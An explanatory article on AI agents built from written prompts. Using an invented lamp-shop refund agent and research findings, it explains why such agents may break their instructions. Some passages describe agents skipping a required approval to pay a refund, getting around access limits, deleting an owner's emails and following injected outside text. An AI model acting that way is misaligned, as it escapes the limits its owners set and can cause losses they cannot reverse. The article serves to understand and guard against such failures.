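# AI agents built by prompt, and the risks of relying on written instructions

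## What a prompt-built agent is

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to decide which steps to take towards a goal, and then takes them, for example by looking up records, sending messages, editing files or moving money. A prompt-built agent is one whose purpose, manner and limits come mainly from written instructions to a ready-made model, rather than from further training or program code. Its builder, the person or team that writes the instructions and connects the model to other software, may need little more than a page of ordinary English. The approach dates from 2023, and by 2026 people were using it for jobs as different as customer service and managing a private inbox.

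A page of instructions is easy to write and change, but a computer does not execute it like program code. The model processes each instruction together with everything else in its input, and usually follows it. The main question about these agents is how far a builder can rely on them to follow their instructions.

### Model, prompt, tools and loop

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes its output piece by piece and typically picks each piece from several likely candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs. On its own, it can only produce text.

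The system prompt is the standing instructions that the builder gives the model before any user speaks. A tool is a function that the model can call to act outside the conversation, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. To call a function, the model only writes out its name and the values to use. *Function calling*, an OpenAI developer manual, divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends the model a request with a list of available tools; the model returns a tool call; the application runs the corresponding code; the application sends a second request that includes the result; and the model returns a final answer or another call. When these steps repeat, they form the agent loop, in which the model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the program adds the result to the text the model reads next.

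*Building effective agents* (Anthropic, December 2024), by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, calls a program with a language model and tools an agent only if the model directs its own process. If the programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance, the program is a workflow. For example, a program that always fetches the order, then has the model classify the complaint, then pays or declines by formula is a workflow, no matter how much of the reading and writing the model does. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes much the same distinction.

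### A refund agent, step by step

Refunds are a stock example in the vendors' manuals, and they make a convenient one. Suppose that Harbour Lamps, a small online shop, wants an agent to deal with customers who ask for their money back. The owner, Maria, writes this system prompt:

> You handle refund requests for Harbour Lamps, an online shop that sells table lamps and shades. Be friendly and brief, and sign every email "Harbour Lamps".
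>
> When a customer asks for money back, look up the order first. Refund the purchase price if the item arrived damaged, or if the customer sent it back unused within 30 days of delivery. We don't refund postage unless the mistake was ours. If there is no order number in the email, ask for it.
>
> Never refund more than $100 without approval. For a larger amount, email Maria, explain the case and wait for her answer.
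>
> If you are unsure about anything else, ask Maria. Don't discuss other customers' orders.

The agent has three tools: `read_orders`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`. A customer writes that the lamp in order 1182 arrived with a cracked base and that she would like a refund.

The surrounding program combines the system prompt, a description of each tool and its inputs, and the customer's email into one long text and sends it to the model. The model has no connection to the shop's database, so it returns a short structured line equivalent to `read_orders(order_id=1182)`. The program recognises the line as a tool call, queries the database and adds the result to the text: one table lamp, $140, delivered three days ago, no earlier refund. Then it sends the whole text, including the system prompt, to the model again.

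The price is above $100. If the model follows Maria's instructions, it next outputs a call to `send_email` with a message to her that explains the case. The program sends the email and adds a note that it was sent. In the next round, the model writes to the customer to explain the delay. It then returns plain text with no tool call, which is a common signal for the loop to stop. Builders usually also cap the number of rounds.

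When Maria answers "fine, refund her", the program adds her answer to the text and starts the loop again. The text now consists of the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the customer's email, the order record, two outgoing emails and Maria's reply. The model reads this and writes `issue_refund(order_id=1182, amount=140)`, and the program issues the refund. The model received everything, including the customer's own words, as one stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text from an outside source as an instruction.

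That stream cannot grow forever, because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. One refund case fits easily, but an agent that works through a month of mail in a single conversation will fill the window. Builders then commonly use compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. In the service that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, the model itself writes the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later.

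Whether an instruction survives compaction depends on where it was written. The program sends Maria's system prompt with every request, so the $100 rule stays in place word for word. If she writes in the middle of the month, "no refunds on the blue lamps until I've spoken to the supplier", that instruction is only part of the conversation, and a summary may leave it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software re-reads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but an instruction typed only into the conversation can disappear.

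### Written rules and enforced rules

Maria's $100 limit is currently a written rule, which exists only in the prompt and holds only if the model follows it. Suppose that the model, once it has the order record, skips the email to Maria and writes `issue_refund(order_id=1182, amount=140)`. Perhaps the sentence about damaged goods outweighed the one about approval, though nobody may ever find out. The program pays out the $140 because the call is well formed, the tool exists, and the code contains no limit.

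An enforced rule is a limit that code or permissions outside the model impose, and it holds whatever the model writes. Maria's programmer can move the limit into the refund tool:

```
def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    total = refunded_so_far(order_id) + amount
    if total > 100 and not owner_approved(order_id, total):
        return "Refused: refunds above $100 need the owner's approval."
    pay_customer(order_id, amount)
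    return "Refund paid."
```

The model can still write the same call, but the function now returns a refusal. The program adds the refusal to the text, and in the next round the model has to do something else.

The code adds up all refunds on the order because a check on each payment alone would let two refunds of $70 through. `owner_approved` must read a record that only Maria can create, for instance by pressing a button in the shop's own software. If the model could fill in the approval itself, the rule would again depend on the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, makes the same distinction in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*: a customer's status comes from a login credential that the model cannot alter, whereas an order quantity comes from the model's own tool call and needs checking. OpenAI's manual advises developers not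 to have the model supply an order number that the program already has.

AWS argues for putting such limits outside both the prompt and the tools. It considers checks in tool code sturdier than prompts, but hard to audit once a company has scattered them over many tools. Its own product is a gateway that intercepts every tool call routed through it, compares the call with a central list of policies, and refuses any call that no policy expressly permits. The gateway became generally available in March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

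AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example similar to the lamp shop. The stated rule is that only a user named John may process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". But the policy tests whether the amount is *less than* 500, so John cannot refund exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but it shows a drawback of enforcement, which is that the computer applies a rule as written, including any mistakes.

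AWS has a commercial interest in this argument, but the makers of agents that run largely on text also acknowledge that their own written instructions are not enforced. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes the safety guardrails in the prompt of this popular personal agent as "advisory". It refers users who want hard limits to tool permissions, approval settings and sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment). Anthropic describes the instruction files of Claude Code as "context, not enforced configuration".

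Most of Maria's half-page prompt will remain written rules. A program can compare a refund with $100, but it can't easily tell whether a customer's account of a cracked base is believable or whether an email is friendly, and such judgements are the reason to use a language model. The enforced limit also doesn't improve decisions about smaller refunds, since the code above will pay $90 on any story the model accepts. And the limit applies only to refunds made through `issue_refund`. If the builder later adds a tool that runs arbitrary commands on the machine where the shop keeps its payment password, the agent could send money without passing that check.

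### How much work each method takes

With conventional programming, Harbour Lamps would have had a web form and a branch of code for each kind of case: damaged, late, unused or wrong colour. The program would behave the same way every time, and the $100 limit would be one line of code. The hard part would be foreseeing the cases and making sense of customers who ignore the form and write three rambling paragraphs. OpenAI's guide recommends agents for work where the rule sets have become unwieldy or the input is free text, and it gives refund approval as an example. The guide says a deterministic solution may be enough for other tasks.

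To train a model further, or fine-tune it, a developer collects many customer emails with the right responses, runs a process that adjusts the model's internal numbers to make such responses more likely, and tests the result. If Maria then raises her limit to $150, the developer may need new examples and another training run. Even then, training makes the model likely to follow the limit but doesn't guarantee that it will. AWS lists training-time alignment alongside system prompts among the controls that can fail.

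With a prompt, Maria changes one number in one sentence. OpenAI's guide defines a complete weather agent in about five lines, with a name, one sentence of instructions and one tool. Schluntz and Zhang found that many common designs need only a few lines of code. In their review of agent designs, *Fundamentals of Building Autonomous LLM Agents*, de Lamo Castrillo, Gidey and colleagues (2025) observe that people can now develop remarkable systems without writing complex algorithms. These are practitioners' impressions, not timed comparisons, but builders save work because they use a model that its developer has already trained.

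The refund agent still contains three functions that a programmer (or another AI system) had to write, and these can be harder to write than the prompt. Schluntz and Zhang spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt for one of their own coding agents. The model kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder, so they changed the tool to accept only full paths. They also recommend testing an agent extensively in a sandbox before putting it to work. An unfinished conventional program tends to break visibly, but an untested prompt will usually produce a fluent agent that handles the first few requests well.

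### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The first prompt-built agents to attract wide attention were two open-source experiments from spring 2023. In AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, the user entered a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program repeatedly fed the model's output back to it. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list. The model carried out the first task, then wrote further tasks and put them in order. The models of that year often repeated steps without making progress, and both projects' designs were more convincing than their results. In June 2023 OpenAI released models trained to write tool calls in a fixed format, which earlier projects had to get through prompting.

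In November 2023 OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could set up without programming by describing them in ordinary language. Users could also upload files and connect outside services, but a custom GPT acted only when somebody wrote to it. Business software followed in 2024, when Salesforce released Agentforce and Microsoft added autonomous agents to Copilot Studio. Both let office staff describe an agent's job in words and choose its data and actions from menus.

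Meanwhile, programmers who worked with coding agents had begun to keep their standing instructions in an instruction file, a text file that the software loads into the agent's prompt. OpenClaw extended this practice beyond programming to a person's whole digital life. Using the project's code history, Willison (2026) dates its first appearance to 24 November 2025, when it was a WhatsApp message relay called Warelay. It was later renamed Clawdbot, then Moltbot, then OpenClaw. Binns (2026) describes it as the "weekend project" of a single developer, Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's own machine, and the owner talks to it through WhatsApp, Discord and similar services.

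An OpenClaw agent consists largely of such files. `AGENTS.md` holds its operating instructions, and `SOUL.md` holds its persona, boundaries and tone. `TOOLS.md` holds notes on how the owner wants tools used but, as OpenClaw points out, does not control which tools exist. The software copies the files into the prompt and by default truncates any file longer than 12,000 characters, so a rule in the missing part does not reach the model unless the agent opens the file. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads a `SOUL.md` in a similar way.

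*OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of these agents, stresses how directly the text of the files affects an agent's behaviour, since the files need no compiling or deployment. The software also wakes the agent about every half hour, so it can act without a message from anyone. The agent can edit the files, including those that contain its owner's limits. However, the tool an agent uses to change OpenClaw's configuration blocks changes to the few protected settings that control how commands run on the owner's machine.

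## Why written instructions may fail to bind an agent

The limits in an OpenClaw agent's files, like most of Maria's prompt, are written rules. There are four main reasons to expect a model to sometimes break such rules: natural language leaves things unstated, instructions reach the model mixed with other text, the model's output varies between runs, and long conversations can weaken or delete the builder's instructions. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

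### Gaps in the instructions

Maria's prompt allows a refund for a lamp returned "unused" within 30 days. It doesn't specify whether a lamp still counts as unused if the customer plugged it in once to test it, how soon a customer has to report damage, or what to do if the customer paid with a gift voucher. Maria could answer each of these questions in seconds, which is probably why she never thought to write the answers down. The things an agent should leave alone are even easier to omit, because the list of them is endless. AI researchers treat this as a version of the frame problem.

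Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated only some of them, and checked the output of three models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a weather warning that only some trips need. Most of the requirements missing from Maria's prompt are conditional.

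Models' guesses about unstated requirements also changed with updates. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of these requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One 2024 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. An agent can therefore do the right thing in testing on a point the prompt never mentions, but may stop doing it after a model update, even if the builder hasn't changed the prompt.

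People are bad at writing everything down, even when they know all the requirements. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants had to convey a complete instruction through a chat, and did so only 34% of the time. Longer prompts can also reduce compliance, which fell by up to 19% as Yang and colleagues stated more requirements.

Maria's line "If you are unsure about anything else, ask Maria" is a sensible answer to the problem, but it helps only if the model treats the case as doubtful. A model can settle on one reading of "unused" and refuse the refund without mentioning the other.

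### One stream of text

Conventional programs can keep instructions and data apart. A database, for example, can receive a query and a customer's name separately, so that nothing in the name can run as part of the query. A language model has no such separation. It reads a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, and computes the next token from all of it.

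The surrounding software marks which text came from the builder, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the builder's text priority. But the marks are themselves part of the sequence, and training only makes the model likely to follow that priority. Nothing in the model blocks the text of an order record from affecting the next tool call. A builder wouldn't want a complete block anyway, since the refund agent needs the order record and the complaint to decide anything. The risk is that the model may follow such text when it reads like an instruction, even if no attacker wrote it. For example, the record may contain a colleague's note from last year about refunding everyone who bought from a faulty batch.

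An agent's model has no contact with orders or customers, only with text about them. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) calls this property linguistic intermediation. Because of it, ambiguous or hostile wording can change what the agent treats as fact. Outside text can therefore override a builder's instructions, though how often this happens depends on the model and needs to be measured.

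### Variation between runs

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal calculate an invented example of a support agent with four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action:

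| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent would turn away about one customer in 50 before looking anything up. Each token also becomes input for the next, and each action determines what the agent reads next, so two runs that diverge at a single token can end in different decisions.

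The formula has no value at temperature zero, so most software takes that setting to mean "always pick the highest-scoring token". This removes the random draw, but the same input still often produces different outputs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

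Providers process many customers' requests in batches. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on repeatable output, the low-level software adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. The reply to Maria's customer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server at that moment. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this varying load as the primary cause of variation at temperature zero.

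Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect of batching in a tiny model with half a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They compared 32,640 token choices made alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. Batching changed the top token in 62 cases, or 0.19%, and in all 62 the leading tokens were nearly tied. Repeating the unbatched runs changed nothing. At that rate, if the changes were independent, more than 40% of 300-token answers would contain at least one. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere, though this includes harmless differences in wording.

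Full-precision arithmetic avoided this kind of variation in the same experiment, but it needs roughly twice the memory and computation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version of its software whose results don't depend on the batch. Even with these fixes, an agent's behaviour can change because a database has changed or the provider has replaced the model. Repeatable output also doesn't guarantee obedience, since an agent could pay out $140 without approval on every run.

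### Long conversations

A rule near the start of the input may lose influence as more text follows it. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software adds a result or an image to the conversation at every step. By the time the arm approaches an obstacle, the input holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the rule about the obstacle is near the beginning. Switching to a stronger model did not remove this weakness.

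*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in scripted debugging sessions with eight formatting rules. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others forbade something, such as bullet points. When the input also contained 20 extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time, so a builder who checked only for required content would have missed the decline. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any length, so this decline isn't inevitable. The results may not carry over to Maria's $100 limit, which concerns money and sits in the system prompt, whereas Gamage's rules concerned formatting and were in a file that the models read in the second turn.

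When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary can leave out a rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, some ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it while it was in full view. After compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. Violations of one of the nine rules tested, a $100 limit on purchases, rose by 43 percentage points.

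Compaction had no effect on rules in a system message that the software preserved, but it raised violations by 50 points when the same rules came from the user during the conversation. This supports the contrast between Maria's $100 limit and her later instruction about the blue lamps. Chen forced the summaries to be short and always followed them with a forbidden request, so the 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. When the summaries could run to 300 words, violations fell to 7%.

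Larger models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary of the session omitted about one of the rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In recordings of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The owner of an OpenClaw agent that deleted her emails in 2026 blamed the loss of such an instruction.

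Whether a written instruction survives summarization may depend partly on the wording of the prompt used to request the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares several such prompts. Anthropic's calls for information such as the current state and the next steps, whereas the prompt in Pi, another agent program, explicitly calls for the user's constraints.

### Long tasks and many requests

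If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of finishing without an error is about 90% for 10 steps and 61% for 50. It would need 99.8% per step to complete 50 steps without an error 90% of the time. *StateGate* (2026), a paper on prompts for long-running agents, applies the same reasoning to rules. An agent that follows each of ten rules 98% of the time, independently, follows all ten 82% of the time.

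An agent that breaks a rule in only 0.5% of cases will still break it 10 times a day on average if it handles 2,000 requests a day. The builder could easily miss this in testing, because 100 independent test cases would show no violation about 61% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, which often helps in long tasks because agents can notice a failed step and try again. Among the models they could judge, Salle and colleagues found that compaction barely changed the task scores of the two with the largest context windows, because the agents could recover most of what they had lost by re-reading their files. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for work such as programming, where mistakes often show up and can be undone. It is a better guide to refunds, because nobody may notice a wrong payment and the money may not come back. An agent also cannot repair a violation by re-reading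 its files if the rule existed only in the conversation.

Errors also cluster in difficult tasks. Suppose that 90% of tasks never cause an error, and that the other 10% carry a 10% risk of one at every step. The average success rate per step is still 99%. If every task carried the same risk, an agent that doesn't repair its errors would complete about 61% of its 50-step tasks. With the errors clustered, it completes about 90% but fails nearly all the hard ones.

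Clustered errors are more dangerous when an agent handles many requests. Every copy of the refund agent uses the same model and prompt, so if one copy handles gift vouchers badly, they all do. A voucher promotion could then cause hundreds of wrong refunds in an afternoon after weeks without any, though the long-run average may still be 10 a day. For the same reason, a second copy of the agent is a poor check on the first. Two independent checks that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000, but two copies with the same weakness will tend to miss the same cases.

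### What a system prompt changes inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, examined how system prompts affect the internal processing of 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a table of numbers, its activations. The researchers put 100 general questions to each model, without a system prompt and with each of 20 short ones, and compared the activations layer by layer. Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA):

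CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two tables of activations, adjusted so that every column averages zero, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tables have the same geometric structure, and 0 means that they are completely dissimilar. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average score was below 0.95. These were the averages for the 14 smaller models:

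| Type of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject area | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant. In the two largest models, safety prompts changed 5.1% and 9.1% of layers, compared with 33.0% and 81.5% for personas. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from any layer's activations with at least 85% accuracy, so the safety prompts did reach the model. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this helps explain why users can get around them.

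The data don't support that conclusion very well. None of the 100 questions was chosen to test a safety rule. A rule against helping with crimes requires no change to an answer about history, whereas a grumpy persona affects every sentence. We would therefore expect small internal changes even in a model that follows its safety rules perfectly. Prompts that imposed restrictions and one that lifted them ("You have no restrictions") affected nearly the same layers, but neither kind gives a model much reason to change its answer to a harmless question. A better test would use requests that the safety prompts forbid.

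The researchers also replaced activations in selected layers with those from a run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing them in the most affected layers changed the output more than replacing them in the least affected ones. But they measured the change by how much of the output was program code, so the result supports their finding about format, not the one about safety.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the leading agents of 2026. Usama and Chang decline to extrapolate to much larger models. Many of the models they tested date from 2024, and few write out their reasoning before they answer. Size alone doesn't predict the effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the share of changed layers levelled off at about 20%, while in the Llama family it rose to 64%. None of the tests involved tools or rules about actions, such as a limit on refunds.

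### The comparison with people

New shop employees usually manage with instructions as loose as Maria's, but they rely less on the written text than a language-model agent does. Perrier and Bennett draw a similar distinction when they answer the objection that people and companies also vary and are still called agents. They argue that a person persists however others describe them, and that stable legal practices hold a company together, whereas a language-model agent depends on the text it receives each time. They are discussing the identity of such agents rather than their obedience, but the difference matters for obedience too. An employee who learned the refund limit on Monday will probably still know it on Friday, even without the note.

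The comparison shows that ambiguity alone doesn't make written instructions useless, and models are getting better at dealing with it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, more than the older Llama model, and most model updates left compliance stable or improved it. Training models to rank the builder's instructions above other text should also reduce how often outside text overrides them. Such gains matter a lot over long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the overall success rate over 50 independent steps from 61% to 95%. But if builders respond by giving agents tasks of 500 steps, the overall rate falls back to 61%.

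Employers don't rely on written instructions alone, either. A till may block a large refund until a manager uses a key, and an employee who ignores the refund limit may lose the job. The comparison with people therefore supports adding enforced rules to agents. Perrier and Bennett suspect that a more rigid system is more consistent but less versatile.

However well a model follows instructions, it can't follow one that is no longer in its input. In Chen's main compaction test, GLM-5.1 wrote its own summaries and broke no rules. When Chen gave it summaries written by a DeepSeek model instead, it broke the rules in 53% of runs.

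## What surveys and usage data show about how agents are built

Maria's shop is invented, and the experiments on compaction and long conversations used scripted tasks. Evidence about agents in everyday use comes from researchers who question builders and from companies that count the agents made with their products. The researchers collect detailed information from small samples, while the companies report counts in the millions, often without making clear what those counts include.

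### Who the researchers asked

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents between April and November 2025. They began with large technology companies in their own professional network, then looked for teams in other industries, countries and sizes of company, a form of snowball sampling. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were in late pilots. Their jobs included processing insurance claims, answering questions about software products and diagnosing server failures.

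The researchers also circulated a 47-question survey at an agent summit, at an industry meetup, in an online course at Berkeley and on social media. They received 306 valid responses. Only 111 respondents reported how far along their system was, and the main results concern 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most results rest on fewer answers still:

| Survey result | Share | Systems with an answer |
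|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by hand, or by hand with a model's help | 79% | 53 |
| Prompt made with an automatic optimiser | 9% | 53 |
| Prompt shorter than 500 tokens | 52% | 33 |
| At most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| Mainly serves the organisation's own employees | 52% | 67 |
| Retrieves confidential data | 69% | 27 to 29 |

Even a random sample of 33 systems would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. People who attend an agent summit and fill in a long form probably know more about agents than most builders do. Some companies' policies kept their teams from giving interviews, and the main results leave out agents that never reached users. Pan and colleagues present the figures as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

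### Why builders write prompts

Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used ready-made models without further training. Five teams fine-tuned models on examples. Three of these teams did so only for certain clients, and four of the five also used ready-made models. The remaining team, which worked on biomedical research, used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results.

Most builders also wrote their prompts themselves. In the survey, 34% wrote them entirely by hand, and 45% had a language model help draft them. Automatic optimisers, which test many versions of a prompt and keep those that score best, were rare. Only one of the interviewed teams had explored them.

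Half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens, which is less than a page of English, and 12% were longer than 10,000 tokens. In the interviews, long prompts mostly belonged to agents that dealt with outside customers. These prompts tended to grow as teams added guardrails, exceptions and company policies. Yang and colleagues found drawbacks to both very short and very long prompts.

Two teams said they did not train a model because ready-made models already met their needs. Others said that training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever they moved to a new version of the underlying model. They also preferred methods they could understand, control and change quickly. Seventeen of the 20 teams wrote their own agent loop instead of using a ready-made framework, partly because the loop is simple to program.

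But moving prompts to a new model takes work. Teams reported that their prompts, surrounding code and tests came to depend on the behaviour of one model, so an upgrade could break an agent that had worked well. At least one team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Unstated requirements are one likely cause, since an updated model may handle them differently. Even so, rewriting and retesting a prompt usually takes less work than retraining a model.

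Some exceptions were due to cost and speed. One company fine-tuned a model for maintaining its infrastructure because its volume of requests made a commercial model too expensive and it already owned the necessary chips. Three of the four teams that had to guarantee a fast response had tuned their models. For teams that used the strongest commercial models, the running costs were negligible compared with the pay of the medical staff or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work.

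### Limits on deployed agents

Most of these agents had limited autonomy. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the builders had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then assesses whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but not which task comes next. Under Schluntz and Zhang's definition, many such systems would be workflows rather than agents. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox with strict automated checks.

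Of the surveyed systems, 68% run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. Step counts were higher when the researchers included prototypes and research systems, which suggests that builders tighten the limits before they release an agent.

However, a limit on steps doesn't ensure that someone approves each important action. Maria's agent can pay out a wrong refund in only two steps, by looking up the order and sending the money. In addition, the survey asked about steps before a *user* intervenes, and the user of a customer-service agent may be the customer.

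Restrictions on access give stronger protection. Six interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it. One of these agents investigates server failures and proposes a repair, which human engineers carry out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments, and one put a layer of its own software between the agent and the company's live systems. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Most of these restrictions are enforced rules, although the teams also relied on prompts to limit behaviour.

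About half of the surveyed systems mainly served employees. Interviewed builders said they released agents internally first because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could step in. External use was more common among the 20 case studies, 15 of which served outside business customers.

Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real users. Some had good reasons. Regulated industries offer little public data, and two teams needed months to collect and label their own. Mistakes by an AI agent in insurance may also go unnoticed until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late.

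People can fill part of this gap. Among the 31 builders who described their evaluation methods, 74% had humans check the agent's output, and 52% used a language model to judge it. But human checks of individual answers are a poor way to find out whether a new model has made an agent slightly worse overall. Teams whose prompts depend on one model's behaviour especially need a fixed set of tests to rerun after every upgrade.

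An agent with read-only access can still reveal a record to the wrong person, which is a risk for the 69% of systems that retrieve confidential data. The interviewed teams put output quality first and treated security mostly as a by-product of restrictions such as read-only access. For privacy, they relied on contracts that forbid model providers to train on their data, but these contracts don't prevent the agent itself from disclosing confidential data.

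The step counts are probably already out of date, because the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) describes a type of product that emerged in the months before July 2026, in which an agent plans a task, carries it out, tests the result and corrects it. Such an agent is useful because it doesn't stop every few steps. One example, Copilot Cowork, became generally available in June and completes multi-step tasks from start to finish.

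### Agents made by office staff

Most of the survey's respondents who gave their job were technical professionals, many of them software or machine-learning engineers. The main evidence about builders like Maria, who isn't a technical professional, is usage data from the companies that sell the tools.

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a February 2026 report on AI security, reported that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest in the US by revenue) had active "low-code/no-code" agents, which people can make with little or no programming. Microsoft counted only agents made with two of its own products, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, that were active in the last 28 days of November 2025. The accompanying announcement, *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, defines an agent as active if it was in production and, in those 28 days, had at least one exchange with a user or completed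 at least one run on its own.

This bar is so low that a company with 100,000 employees would qualify if one of them asked one agent one question. The figure shows that most of the largest American companies have at least tried such tools, but not how much they use them. Microsoft also says in a regional press release that non-technical employees created many of the agents. That may well be true, but the published method describes only which products Microsoft measured and how it defined activity, not what jobs the builders had.

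Changing the definition can also create misleading trends. The journalist Floyd March (2025) reported in *Microsoft Hits 1MN+ Custom AI Agent Milestone* that 90% of the Fortune 500 had begun to use Copilot Studio. That figure counts every company that had ever started, while the later figure of 80% counts only those with an active agent in a single month, so the drop doesn't mean that companies were giving up on agents.

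*Cyber Pulse* also states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work. This figure comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders, which Microsoft commissioned from the research firm Hypothesis Group in the summer of 2025. Security leaders can describe their own habits or estimate their colleagues', but they are not a sample of employees in general. The regional press release nevertheless presents the 29% as what employees themselves report. Security leaders are better placed to say whether their organisations have security controls specifically for generative AI, and only 47% said they did.

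Newer figures are larger but no easier to interpret. According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), the number of active agents in Microsoft 365, its office software, grew 15-fold between March 2025 and March 2026, and 18-fold in large enterprises. An agent again counts as active if it was used or ran autonomously at least once in 28 days. Without the starting number, we can't tell whether the 15-fold increase reflects a small product catching on or a major change in office work.

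The most recent count is from 17 November 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Registered agents may not be active, and the register also includes agents from Salesforce, Amazon, Google and other companies, however they were built. The 50 million is therefore not comparable with the one million custom agents that, by March's account, Microsoft's customers built in a single quarter of early 2025.

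The number of agents in a system depends on how people count. The research company Kantar has a "people agent" for questions about human resources. Microsoft describes it as a system of about 10 agents, so a register could list it as one agent or as about 10.

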